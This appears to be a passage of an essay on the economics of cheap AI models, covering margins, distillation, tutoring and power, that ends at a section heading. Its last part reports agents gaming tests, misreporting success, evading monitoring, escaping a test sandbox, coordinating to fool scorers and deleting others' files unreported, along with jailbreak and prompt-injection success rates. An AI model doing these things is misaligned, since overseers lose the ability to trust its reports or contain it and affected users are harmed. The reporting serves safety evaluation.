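*Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $2.4 billion on serving tokens to customers. That is a gross margin of about 85%, the figure in the title of Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. Before Anthropic filed its S-1, however, the research firm PitchBook (2026) had estimated a margin of about 44% for the second quarter.

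Most of the gap seems to come from how gross margin is defined. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure expenses totalled $8.9 billion in the half-year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Kahn gives $9.7 billion for research computing alone, which can't be right if the total is $8.9 billion. Serving customers accounts for roughly a quarter of the total, and most of the remaining $6.5 billion presumably goes on training and research. If all $8.9 billion counted as a cost of sales, the margin would be 45%, close to PitchBook's estimate. Sacra, a firm that analyses private companies, warns against treating Anthropic's ratio of revenue to computing as a gross margin.

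Anthropic's 85% gross margin means it was selling tokens for much more than they cost to serve, but that doesn't mean it could afford a deep price cut. If it had charged half as much for the same volume in the first half of the year, its gross margin would still have been about 70%. But the $5.7 billion left after serving customers would not have covered its other $6.5 billion in computing costs, let alone salaries.

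Anthropic has little room to cut that computing bill later. It has promised to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) examines seven of the contracts, worth $630 billion in total, and finds that Anthropic can't cancel 70% of them by value. But many of its customers can leave with little or no notice. As of June, they had committed to about $10.8 billion of future purchases.

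This mismatch could make a later price war worse. When a developer must pay rent on its chips whether or not it uses them, serving one more customer costs it very little extra, so almost any price is better than leaving the chips idle. Anthropic was short of chips in the third quarter and had no reason to sell that cheaply, but it would have one if demand fell below the capacity it has ordered.

The other developers' finances are harder to see. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* puts OpenAI's costs at $34 billion, nearly half of it paid to Microsoft, its main supplier of computing and one of its investors. OpenAI and Anthropic have both fallen short of their own gross margin forecasts, Muppidi reports in *Why OpenAI, Anthropic Missed Their Own Gross Margin Forecasts*. UBS estimates that Chinese developers earn gross margins of 20% to 40% while charging a tenth to a fifth of foreign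 prices. A developer that charges $0.15 per million tokens and keeps 30% of it earns less than five cents, while one that charges $1.00 and keeps 85% earns 19 times as much.

### Copying a leader's investment

A leading developer can also lose its price advantage when rivals distil its models, which they can do by buying answers like any other customer and training on them. Lower token prices make this cheaper. A million worked solutions of 5,000 tokens each would cost $250,000 at Anthropic's price for Claude Fable 5.1, $50 per million output tokens, and $50,000 at GPT-6.1 Sol's price of $10. The follower still has to pre-train its own model, but it gets the benefit of the leader's very expensive post-training for a tiny fraction of the price.

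Economists call this free-riding. In terms of the inequality from *The Reverse Big Push*, the leader pays the full training cost F, and the follower reaches a similar level for much less. Competition then pushes prices down sooner, so the leader has less time to charge a high price and less reason to pay F. Closed developers' terms of use generally forbid customers from using model outputs to train competing models.

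A common reply is that these developers trained their own models on other people's writing, often without permission, and that distillation is an ordinary technique they also use. The public also benefits from the copying if the follower's model is cheap, at least while leaders keep investing. It is unclear how much of the price war was caused by distillation, because followers have made real improvements of their own, such as the efficient training of DeepSeek-V3.

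Distillation also helps the leaders, because the company that owns the strongest model can use it to train cheaper ones before any outsider has access. Anthropic released the small Claude Haiku 5.5 two weeks after Opus 5.5. Village's *Closed AI models now dominate the price-performance frontier* (2026) suggests this is one reason closed models regained the lead on value in the autumn.

Village, a data company, estimated each model's ability from public benchmarks and its cost per task from testers' records. It then found the most capable model at each of 201 budgets, from 1% of the cost of running GPT-5 to three times that cost. Open-weight models were the most capable at 41% of the budgets in June, but at only 3% by October 31, the lowest share in Village's figures, which start in 2024. GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Haiku 5.5 had replaced them at most of the budgets where they used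 to lead.

Open models' share has fallen like this before. In September 2025, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp was the best buy at nearly half of all budgets in the week it came out. Open models' share was 52% at the end of that quarter and 30% three months later. A new open model could reverse the latest fall just as quickly.

The result also depends on the range of budgets. When Village included much smaller ones, the open share in October rose to 16%, because tiny open models are still the best choice for the smallest budgets. Companies that run open models on their own hardware may pay less than the prices Village used. The benchmarks may also overstate the ability of distilled models, whether open or closed.

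### Are models already a commodity?

In *Up the Stack*, Narayanan and Kapur make a careful case that competition will soon erode developers' margins, because selling inference meets the conditions for Bertrand competition unusually well. At least three companies produce frontier models that perform alike, at similar cost. Each can serve customers anywhere, so none has a local monopoly. They can change prices freely, and cheaper models just behind the frontier make it hard for them to agree to keep prices high. Customers can switch models by changing a setting in their routing software.

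Narayanan and Kapur argue from history that companies which build infrastructure seldom keep much of the value it creates. Telecom companies laid far more fibre in the late 1990s than anyone needed, and prices crashed. Airlines typically have net margins of 2% to 4%. Narayanan and Kapur acknowledge that a colleague, Mihir Kshirsagar, reads the history differently and blames regulation for the low profits of railway, electricity and telecom companies.

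They also calculate that developers couldn't make up for thin margins with volume. With a net margin of 5%, recovering $4 trillion to $8 trillion of investment in five years would take $16 trillion to $32 trillion of revenue a year, and the higher figure is about a quarter of the world's output. This overstates the problem, because net margin already includes the cost of a data centre, spread over its working life, as an expense. A company with a 5% net margin has therefore already recovered that part of its investment, though it would still have little to spare in a bad year.

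Prices only partly fit the theory. In September, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both cost $10 for input and $50 for output, exactly 100 times the price of GPT-6 Luna. If AI models were a true commodity, buyers would not pay 100 times as much for one model as for another, and a seller would not have a gross margin of 85%, especially one like Anthropic, which earns about 80% of its revenue from businesses that pay by use.

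Narayanan and Kapur would answer that this is temporary. They expect the computing shortage to end, and they expect competition to reduce margins once developers can no longer gain a lead by training ever larger models. Two recent premiums support their view, since in each case the developer undercut its own product within a month. OpenAI released Astra on September 3 at $10 and $50, then on September 29 released GPT-6.1 Sol, which Woolf found comparable, at a fifth of the price. Woolf also considers Opus 5.5 better than Fable 5.1, which is three weeks older and costs two and a half times as much.

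That is an important difference from the worked example with two identical sellers. A developer that replaces its own best model every few weeks loses the premium on the old one but may earn a new premium on the next. It can make money this way as long as it stays ahead and can pay for the next model. So the market in late 2026 looks like a commodity market for capabilities that several companies have matched, with a small, expensive market above it.

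### Selling more than tokens

If the price of tokens falls to cost, developers can still sell something else. Narayanan and Kapur see only two ways out of what they call the "commodity trap". A developer could gain a near-monopoly on models, which they consider unlikely, or move into products built on them. Enterprise software companies have kept gross margins of 75% or more for decades, largely because customers find it hard to leave.

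Products like ChatGPT and Claude Code begin to tie customers to a provider, since people get used to them in a way they don't get used to a raw model. An assistant that has stored a company's documents, past conversations and working procedures ties the customer more closely, because it is hard to replace even when the model inside it is easy to swap. In June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Tag, which works more like a colleague than a tool. If such an agent worked with every team, it would pick up knowledge that nobody had written down, and Narayanan and Kapur warn that it could become an employee the company can't fire.

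Contracts can also keep customers from leaving. Anthropic has been offering businesses cheaper tokens if they commit to minimum spending over several years. Some of the $600 million it lost to lower prices was therefore the cost of keeping customers.

Other companies are in a better position to do this. Microsoft and Google can include AI in office software that businesses already pay for, so it seems to cost nothing extra. Much of the data that would tie customers to an assistant is stored in systems run by firms such as Salesforce and SAP. Experienced buyers may insist on the right to take their data elsewhere, and competition authorities can easily spot restrictive contracts.

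Developers, though, would gain a source of profit that a price war over tokens can't easily reduce. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, whom Narayanan and Kapur cite, expects a divided market in which customers at the frontier of their fields pay a high premium for products built on the best closed models and everyone else makes do with open ones. He predicts that the leading developers will let their business of selling plain access to models decay in order to protect the products that earn more.

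## Who gains when capable AI is cheap

In the divided market that Lambert predicts, most people would use models some way behind the best, but they could still gain a lot from them. Economists measure this gain as consumer surplus, the difference between what a service is worth to a buyer and what the buyer pays.

Suppose a service that drafts business letters is worth $50 a month to one shopkeeper, $20 to a second and $5 to a third, and costs $1 per customer to provide. At a price of $10, the first two subscribe and gain $40 and $10. If the price falls to $2, their gains rise to $48 and $18, and the third shopkeeper also subscribes and gains $3.

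| | Price $10 | Price $2 |
|---|---|---|
| Subscribers | 2 | 3 |
| Consumer surplus | $50 | $69 |
| Seller's profit | $18 | $3 |

The shopkeepers gain $19 and the seller loses $15. Only the $4 difference is new value, and it all comes from the third shopkeeper, who gets something worth $5 that costs $1 to supply. If the service had cost $9 to provide before the price fell, the seller's profit would have risen from $2 to $3 and everyone would be better off. Lower costs probably explain most of the fall in AI prices, so much of buyers' gains did not come out of developers' profits.

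Consumer surplus leaves out harm to third parties. It also understates what poor people gain, because it depends on what they can pay. A family living on a few dollars a day can't pay $50 a month for a tutor, no matter how much their child would learn.

Some people can't use an online AI service even if they can afford it. A village school may have no internet connection, and a clinic may not be allowed to send patients' records to another company. Both could instead run a small open-weight model on a computer in the building. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) argues that poorer countries can benefit from low-cost "small AI" without building giant models of their own, and mentions tools that work by text message, by voice call and on basic phones.

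### The price of a year's tutoring

Good human tutoring raises pupils' scores by about 0.3 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores are spread), but in the United States it often costs several thousand dollars per pupil per year. An AI tutor would cost far less, though how much less depends on the model.

In a trial in Sierra Leone, described below, an average conversation between pupils and the AI tutor had about 15 messages. Suppose a pupil sends eight messages a day and receives eight replies, on 200 days a year. Each message is 30 tokens long and each reply 200, and the model also writes 300 tokens of hidden reasoning per reply. It starts with 1,000 tokens of instructions and rereads the conversation before every reply. A session then uses about 15,000 input tokens and 4,000 output tokens, which makes 3 million and 0.8 million over the year:

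cost per year = 3 × input price + 0.8 × output price

Anthropic's and OpenAI's best generally available models each cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens in November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* and OpenAI's *Flagship models*. OpenAI charges $0.10 and $0.50 for its small model, GPT-6 Luna. For comparison, the World Bank's *Education Finance Watch 2024* reports that governments in low-income countries spent an average of $55 per person aged 5 to 24 on education in 2022.

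| Daily session | Frontier model, per year | Share of $55 | Small model, per year | Share of $55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 exchanges | $56 | 102% | $0.70 | 1.3% |
| 30 exchanges | $328 | 596% | $4.10 | 7.5% |

Caching would reduce the $328 to about $145. The $55 average includes young people who aren't in school, so spending per pupil is higher. Even so, most of these governments can't afford a frontier tutor, while a small model's tokens would cost little.

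Tokens may be the smallest part of the cost, though. If two pupils share a $100 tablet that lasts four years, it costs each of them $12.50 a year, 18 times as much as the small model. Sharing the tablet among five classes would cut that to $2.50. Pupils who can't read well need a tutor they can talk to. OpenAI charges $0.05 a minute for live voice conversation, so twenty minutes a day would cost $200 a year.

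A school could also run the model on its own computer. A $2,000 computer that lasts four years and serves 500 pupils costs $1 per pupil per year before electricity. It would have to produce about 93 tokens a second over a six-hour school day, which a good consumer graphics card can do with a model that uses 3 billion parameters per token. The pupils would still need devices, and a model that small might be a poor tutor.

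Schools could also spend the money on something other than AI. The World Bank's *How to boost learning in low-income countries* lists structured lesson plans in Kenya at $4 per pupil per year, and teaching children by level instead of age at $4.50 in India and $11 in Madagascar. A similar programme cost $87 per pupil in Guinea, so low costs in one country may not carry over to another. An extra $5 would be nearly a tenth of the average budget per pupil in a low-income country. Budgets also depend on donors. Aid paid for 31% of public education spending in Sierra Leone between 2022 and 2024, according to the World Education Blog (2026), and by 2025 a third of low- and lower-middle-income countries had lost at least a third of their education aid.

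### Whether pupils learn more

The Sierra Leone trial is the most encouraging evidence that an AI tutor can help in a poor country. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) covers 1,763 pupils in 48 mathematics classes at 12 schools. Within each school and year group, the researchers randomly chose half the classes to use Gemini in two of their four weekly lessons for eight weeks. Pupils worked in pairs, each sharing a device, with a version of Gemini that guides them towards an answer. Teachers planned the lessons and led discussions afterwards.

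Pupils in the Gemini classes gained 0.26 standard deviations more than the others, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to the 60th. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.49, so the true effect could be very small or nearly twice the estimate. Google and Fab AI equate the gain to between 1.2 and 1.7 years of normal progress in low- and middle-income countries. That figure is so large for an eight-week programme partly because normal progress is slow. The conversion implies that pupils usually gain only about 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations a year.

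Stronger pupils gained most. The effect grew by 0.195 for each standard deviation in a pupil's starting score. A pupil one standard deviation above average gained about 0.45, while a pupil one standard deviation below gained about 0.06. The researchers suspect that lower motivation and poorer reading and digital skills held weaker pupils back.

The control classes had no tablets or structured pair work, so some of the gain may have come from those rather than the AI. A local staff member at each school charged devices and fixed technical problems. With the token counts assumed above, all the conversations in the trial would cost about $2,000 at today's frontier prices, or $25 with GPT-6 Luna. Paying 12 staff for nine weeks probably cost more than either. The pupils also used Gemini's larger Pro models, so it is unclear whether a much cheaper model would have done as well.

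A longer trial in the United States had weaker results. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) followed 18 middle schools in Tennessee for two school years. They randomly assigned year groups to use Khan Academy, a website for practising mathematics, with its AI tutor Khanmigo during daily sessions for pupils who had fallen behind. Scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about what earlier research on Khan Academy without an AI tutor would predict.

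Most pupils rarely used the tutor. In the second year, 96% of them messaged it at least once, but the median pupil did so on only a third of practice days, and in 17% of the exercises where they had made a mistake. Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Many of the rest were bare answers to the tutor's questions, partly because the tutor is designed to elicit them. Some pupils made unrelated requests, such as for jokes or an essay on the history of pizza.

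In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Sal Khan, the founder of Khan Academy, emphasises a different figure from the same study, an estimated gain of 0.14 standard deviations for a full year of active participation. That is a fair estimate of what the programme does for pupils who stay in it, but it includes the effect of all the ordinary practice, so it can't show that the AI tutor helped.

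The programme was still good value at about $15 per pupil per year. Raising scores by a tenth of a standard deviation cost $19 to $25, compared with $1,000 for human tutoring that costs $3,000 and raises scores by 0.3 standard deviations. But if the practice exercises produced most of the gain, a cheaper AI model would improve the results very little.

Low use is common in other programmes too. According to LA School Report, pupils in two US districts averaged about two and five minutes a week with another AI tutoring programme, although they were supposed to have two 30-minute sessions. In India, Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal studied 83 government boarding schools that already had access to Khan Academy, and credit the learning gains to supervised support in the schools (*How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains*). Oreopoulos and Low also describe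 an experiment in 11 Ghanaian schools, which found gains of about 0.36 standard deviations from a mathematics tutor on WhatsApp, with two sessions a week during school time. In the more successful programmes, adults set aside time for the software and made sure pupils used it.

AI can also make learning worse. In another experiment that Oreopoulos and Low describe, high-school pupils with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but did worse in a later exam they took without it. A version that gave guidance avoided this harm. Cheap access to a general chatbot could therefore leave some pupils worse off than having no access.

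### Why use is growing faster in rich countries

Poorer countries are falling further behind richer ones in AI use even as AI gets cheaper, which suggests that price is not the main obstacle. In the second half of 2025, 24.7% of working-age people in the Global North (broadly, the richer countries) used AI, compared with 14.1% in the Global South, according to Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026). Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report 2026 Q1* (2026) gives figures of 27.5% and 15.4% for the first quarter of 2026, so the gap grew from 10.6 to 12.1 percentage points.

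These figures suggest that something other than price is holding many people back, but they don't prove that price is irrelevant. Many people use free chatbots, so cheaper tokens make no direct difference to them. The figures also count users, so they can't show whether a clinic or a school has started using AI for something it couldn't previously afford.

Nearly four billion people lack at least one of the basics needed to use AI, such as electricity, an internet connection or a device, according to Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report*. Language is a separate obstacle, because even a free model is of little use to someone whose language it handles badly. Countries such as Malawi and Laos, whose main languages have little written material for training models, have low rates of use even after Microsoft adjusts for income and internet access. In early 2026, use grew fastest in South Korea, Thailand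 and Japan, which Microsoft attributes partly to models' better performance in Asian languages.

The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* adds weak data, skills, management and institutions to the list of obstacles. These obstacles compound. If half the pupils in a district have electricity, half of those have a usable device and connection, and half of those can read well enough to use an AI tutor, a free one reaches one pupil in eight.

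When each AI answer costs almost nothing, a charity can afford to offer a service by text message, or a developer can adapt a model to a language with few paying customers. But cheaper AI doesn't supply the electricity needed to use it, and richer countries that already have electricity can benefit from each price cut straight away.

### Does cheap AI disperse power?

Supporters of commoditisation also expect it to give users more control. A hospital with only one possible supplier has to accept that supplier's prices, rules and interruptions. Anthropic's customers, for example, lost access to Claude Fable 5 until the company restored it. A hospital that can switch to another developer, or run an open-weight model itself, is in a stronger position. The World Bank wants countries to make sure their national systems work with several providers. A coalition of AI companies and open-source groups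 argued in a July 2026 letter that open weights help customers avoid depending on one supplier.

Having many suppliers helps customers only if they can switch. Suppose the hospital spent $100,000 adapting one model to its work. Its staff now know the model's weaknesses, so adapting the next version will cost only $40,000. Adapting a rival's model would cost $100,000, so the hospital stays unless the rival saves it at least $60,000. If the first developer has published tools that also work with other models, adapting the rival's might cost $70,000, and a saving of $30,000 would be enough.

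Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) analyse this choice mathematically in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*. In their setup, an established developer sets a price and decides how much technical information to publish. A customer then adapts the developer's model and gains experience with it, and a rival arrives in the second period. The published information makes both the developer's model and the rival's easier to adapt.

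The developer's best strategy depends on how much the customer learns that is useful only with the first model. If the customer learns very little of this kind, the developer publishes everything, charges a high price and lets the customer leave later. If the customer learns more, the developer keeps the price high but publishes less, to make leaving harder. If the customer learns a great deal, the developer charges a low price and publishes more, though not everything, because the customer will gain enough experience with the model to stay anyway. A low price can therefore be a way to make customers dependent.

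Government intervention can backfire in this model. If a law forces the developer to publish everything, the developer may no longer keep its customers, so it has no reason to charge a low price at the start. Customers then adapt the AI model less in the first period, and this loss can exceed the later benefit of easier switching. Xu and colleagues call this the "openness trap". The trap can disappear if customers can take their experience with them to another AI model. Subsidies for using AI can also fail, because the developer sometimes raises its price by more than the subsidy.

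The analysis has only one established developer, one rival and one customer, so it can't show how often any of this happens. It probably fits assistants, which are hard to replace, better than raw access to models. Still, it gives governments a reason to consider not only price but also whether customers can move their data, tests and instructions to another model.

Power can also move to companies that supply something every model needs. Kannegieter expects commoditisation to shift value to applications and to chips and computing infrastructure. After DeepSeek's cheap models shook the stock market in January 2025, shares in the chip companies Nvidia, ASML and TSMC recovered, because people would probably use AI more if it were cheaper. A hospital might choose from twenty models and still rent the computers for all of them from one cloud company. Alibaba gives away its Qwen models and profits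 by charging customers to run them on its cloud. Microsoft and Google have a similar advantage because they can distribute AI through their office software.

Open-weight models also depend on a small number of developers. Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, counted more than 150,000 published variants of Qwen in August 2026, according to Xu and colleagues. All of them began with models that Alibaba chose to release. Meta made its Llama models widely available through 2025 but did not release the weights of Muse Spark in April 2026. People with copies of Llama can keep using them but cannot make Meta release its next model.

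Cheap open models therefore give people lasting control over existing AI capabilities. They do much less to spread control over chips, cloud computing or the next frontier model, which matter most to people who worry that a few companies will control far more powerful AI.

### Worse AI for poorer people

Critics of a cheap tier worry that it gives poorer people a worse service. A family that can pay $56 a year gets a frontier tutor, while a poorer family gets a model that makes more mistakes or works badly in the family's language. Richer users can also protect themselves better when a model is wrong. Someone with a doctor can check a chatbot's medical advice, which is often impossible for people who use the chatbot because there is no doctor.

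The usual reply is that people without a tutor or a doctor should compare a cheap model with having nothing, and even a mediocre tutor can be worth having. The tutor a poorer family can afford also improves over time. If the cost of a given ability falls 13-fold a year, today's $56 tutor would cost about $4.30 in a year and 33 cents in two. The richer family would have something better by then, but the poorer child would have a tutor as good as today's best.

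This is a good argument for a service that adds to what people already have and whose mistakes do little damage. It is weaker if a government uses cheap AI as a reason to hire fewer teachers or nurses, because the alternative to the AI is then a person rather than no help at all. It also fails when a bad answer is worse than none, as it can be when someone asks what dose of a medicine to take.

A pupil's position relative to others matters too. Suppose two pupils are competing for one university place, and AI raises the richer pupil's score by 0.3 standard deviations and the poorer pupil's by 0.1. Both know more mathematics, but the poorer pupil is now less likely to get the place. The Sierra Leone results show that a gap can widen even when everyone has the same model, so giving poorer pupils a better model would not be enough. They would also need help with reading and with using the tutor,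 and that help costs more than the tokens.

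## How safe the cheap models themselves are

People who can afford only a cheap model depend on how well that model behaves. A weaker model can do less damage, which is one reason for optimism. A model that can't break into a computer network won't do so, whether somebody asks it to or it goes wrong by itself.

METR reasoned similarly about Anthropic's models. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, or acting on aims that their developer didn't intend. Three METR researchers agreed in October that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). They called the report "far from adequate for confidently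 ruling out misalignment". They relied on Anthropic's internal version of it and described their own review as relatively lightweight.

Limited capability protects people only for a while, because cheap models keep catching up with frontier models, as GPT-5.6 Luna did with o3. METR judged the July 2026 frontier too limited in capability for a catastrophe, so by its reasoning a cheap model that reaches that level in 2027 would still be fairly safe. Once frontier models become too capable for their limits to be reassuring, cheap models may become dangerous in the same way a year or so later.

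In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that the abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. The delay before cheap models catch up with frontier models is still useful, because developers can find dangerous behaviour in an expensive model before millions of people run a cheap one with the same abilities.

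### Small failures and heavy use

The harm a model does depends on how much people use it, how often it fails and how bad each failure is:

expected harm = number of tasks × failure rate × average harm per failure

Suppose a cheap model replaces an expensive one. Each of its failures does a tenth as much harm, but it fails four times as often, and people use it ten times as much because it costs so little.

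| | Expensive model | Cheap model |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1 million | 10 million |
| Failure rate | 1% | 4% |
| Number of failures | 10,000 | 400,000 |
| Average harm per failure | $100 | $10 |
| Total expected harm | $1 million | $4 million |
| Expected harm per task | $1.00 | $0.40 |

The total quadruples, although each task is less than half as risky as before. People also get ten times as many tasks done, so the larger total doesn't by itself show that they are worse off. But if the next version of the cheap model is more capable and its average failure costs $50, the total would rise to $20 million at the same failure rate and level of use. The developer would have to cut the failure rate from 4% to 0.2% to bring the total back to $1 million.

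An average can also hide rare disasters. If one failure in 10 million caused $10 billion of damage, that would add $1,000 to the average harm per failure, ten times the $100 in the table. A model too weak to cause such a disaster could therefore be much safer overall, even if it made many small mistakes. METR's argument is about this kind of catastrophic harm, so it is less reassuring about deleted files or bad medical advice.

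Most reported failures are minor. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of AI agents misbehaving. An AI classifier rated 40.7% as harmless, 38.1% as causing recoverable losses, and 3.4% as involving irreversible or critical harm. Nobody has verified the reports, and people probably post about bad failures more readily than dull ones. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) gives a better idea of frequency. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in around 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions, and seriously evaded monitoring in around 2%.

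Failures tend to become more serious as models become more capable. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, finds that more capable models cheat in more sophisticated ways. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and attacked the model-sharing website Hugging Face. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board while looking for ways to deceive the test's scoring system.

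One experiment found that learned cheating also spread further in GPT-4.1 than in the smaller GPT-4.1-mini. The paper *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* describes training models to cheat on tasks where cheating did little harm. Successful cheating on tasks where it would do serious harm then rose from 28% to 78%. The tasks were artificial and similar in structure. The experiment also counted only successful cheating, so the effect may have been smaller in GPT-4.1-mini partly because it was worse at cheating.

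### How often models cheat

The security company Gray Swan tests how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for instance by tampering with the program that scores their work. In one of the test's 25 scenarios, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was still using, then finished without reporting it. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, gives results for 20 models.

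| Model | Developer | Position in the developer's range | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | Flagship, November | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | Cheaper line, November | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | Flagship, November | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | Half of Fable's price, September | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | New generation, November | 8.0% |
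| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | Predecessor of Opus 5.5, July | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | Several | Various | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | September | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | Cheaper line, previous generation | 62.8% |

Gemini 3.8 Flash behaved worse than Gemini 4 Neon, but it is older as well as from a cheaper line, so the comparison can't separate the effect of size from that of age. All the Gemini 4 models that Gray Swan tested cheated in less than 20% of runs, which suggests that much of the difference comes from the change of generation.

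Comparisons within other companies support the same conclusion. Sol and Astra came out on the same day and have nearly the same cheating rate, although Sol belongs to a line that OpenAI has sold for far less. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 have the same rate, although one costs twice as much as the other. Opus 5.5 also costs less than Opus 5 and needs less computing to run, yet it cheats less than a third as often. Price is only a rough guide to size, which these companies don't publish. The rates are also imprecise, but the confidence interval for Opus 5.5, 1.2% to 7.8%, is well below 14.1%.

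A model's safety depends more on its developer than on its price. Grok 4.7 came out one day before Opus 5.5 and cheated about 12 times as often. Open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were also among those that cheated most, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Publishing a model's weights doesn't change its behaviour, so these companies' training is the more likely cause.

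Gray Swan's ranking changes when it tests indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as a web page. Attackers succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon in 2.3% of cases and Gemini 4 Carbon in 2.5%, the two best results, according to Eastmoney's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026). The rate was 64.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a later version of Moonshot's enormous K3, and 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. If size determined how safe a model was, the rankings should be similar on both tests. Google's models do moderately well on the first test and extremely well on this one, as one would expect if each company had worked harder on some problems than on others.

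A cheap model can also be very hard to misuse. In Gray Swan's November competition, people tried to make 24 models break their rules. The inexpensive GPT-6.1 Terra was the hardest to break. Only 0.3% of attempts against it succeeded, compared with 11.4% for Nemotron. If every attempt had the same independent chance, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be about 3% for Terra and 70% for Nemotron.

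Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself, but it also sells private ones to AI developers. Government testers have no such customers, and they too have found bad behaviour in the most advanced models. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five frontier models tested by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most did not admit it when asked. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that Astra attacked forbidden targets more often than the older, cheaper GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. The attacks were simulated, and AISI had turned off the filters that OpenAI uses to block them. AISI compared Astra only with other OpenAI models, so the result doesn't show how it compares with a cheap open-weight model.

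### Do small models refuse less?

Besides cheating, which nobody asks for, a model can fail by doing something harmful that a user requests. Pal (2026), in *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, gave 12 models 400 harmful requests on subjects such as fraud, harassment and cybercrime, then repeated the requests in forms designed to get past the models' safeguards. The table shows how often 11 of the models complied.

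| Model | Parameters | Plain requests | Disguised requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.5 billion | 11.8% | 70.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 billion | 8.8% | 51.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72 billion | 1.8% | 12.6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1 billion | 16.0% | 65.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3 billion | 10.6% | 53.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 3.4% | 17.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 3.8 billion | 4.8% | 25.4% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 47 billion | 6.0% | 41.0% |
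| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 1.8% | 12.0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | Not public | 2.0% | 13.4% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | Not public | 1.8% | 9.4% |

Within the Qwen and Llama families, larger models were much safer. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model complied with plain harmful requests 7 percentage points more often than the 72-billion-parameter one, and with disguised harmful requests 39 points more often. A company that tested both models only with plain requests could conclude that the cheaper one was nearly as safe.

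Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini is an exception to the pattern. It has only slightly more parameters than Llama-3.2-3B but complied less than half as often with disguised requests. Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model with over 12 times as many parameters as Phi, did much worse. Pal also examined activity inside two of the small models. Phi seemed to keep a clear distinction between requests to refuse and requests to answer, even when they were disguised, while the smallest Qwen model lost that distinction. The test used only 120 pairs of examples, but it suggests that a small model can learn the distinction.

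Some of the apparent effect of size may have other causes. Pal ran the small open models on a free graphics chip at 4-bit precision and used the large ones through online services. The small and large Llama models also came from different generations. An AI classifier judged the answers, and its judgements matched a human checker's less often on the models that failed most. When Pal excluded incoherent answers, the small models other than Phi still averaged about 40%, compared with 16% for the large ones. Phi's rate fell to 16.2%, about the same as Llama-3.1-70B's.

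The smallest models often gave incoherent answers. The half-billion-parameter Qwen model gave neither a clear refusal nor a clear answer 31.1% of the time, compared with 0.8% for DeepSeek-V3. Many of those replies would be of little use to someone seeking dangerous help, but this protection exists only because the model is too confused to be useful to ordinary users either, and it disappears once small models improve enough to be useful.

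Earlier studies disagree about whether size affects safety, as Pal acknowledges. HarmBench, the paper that introduced a standard set of harmful requests, tested families of models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters and found no link between size and safety within a family. It suggested that training data and methods mattered more. A study of models distilled from DeepSeek found that attacks succeeded more often as size increased, from about 33% at 1.5 billion parameters to 55% at 32 billion. Two studies of small models found that the smaller ones were less safe. In one, a model with 1.6 billion parameters was about four times as easy to misuse with direct requests as a 12-billion-parameter model from the same family.

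### What shrinking a model does to its safety

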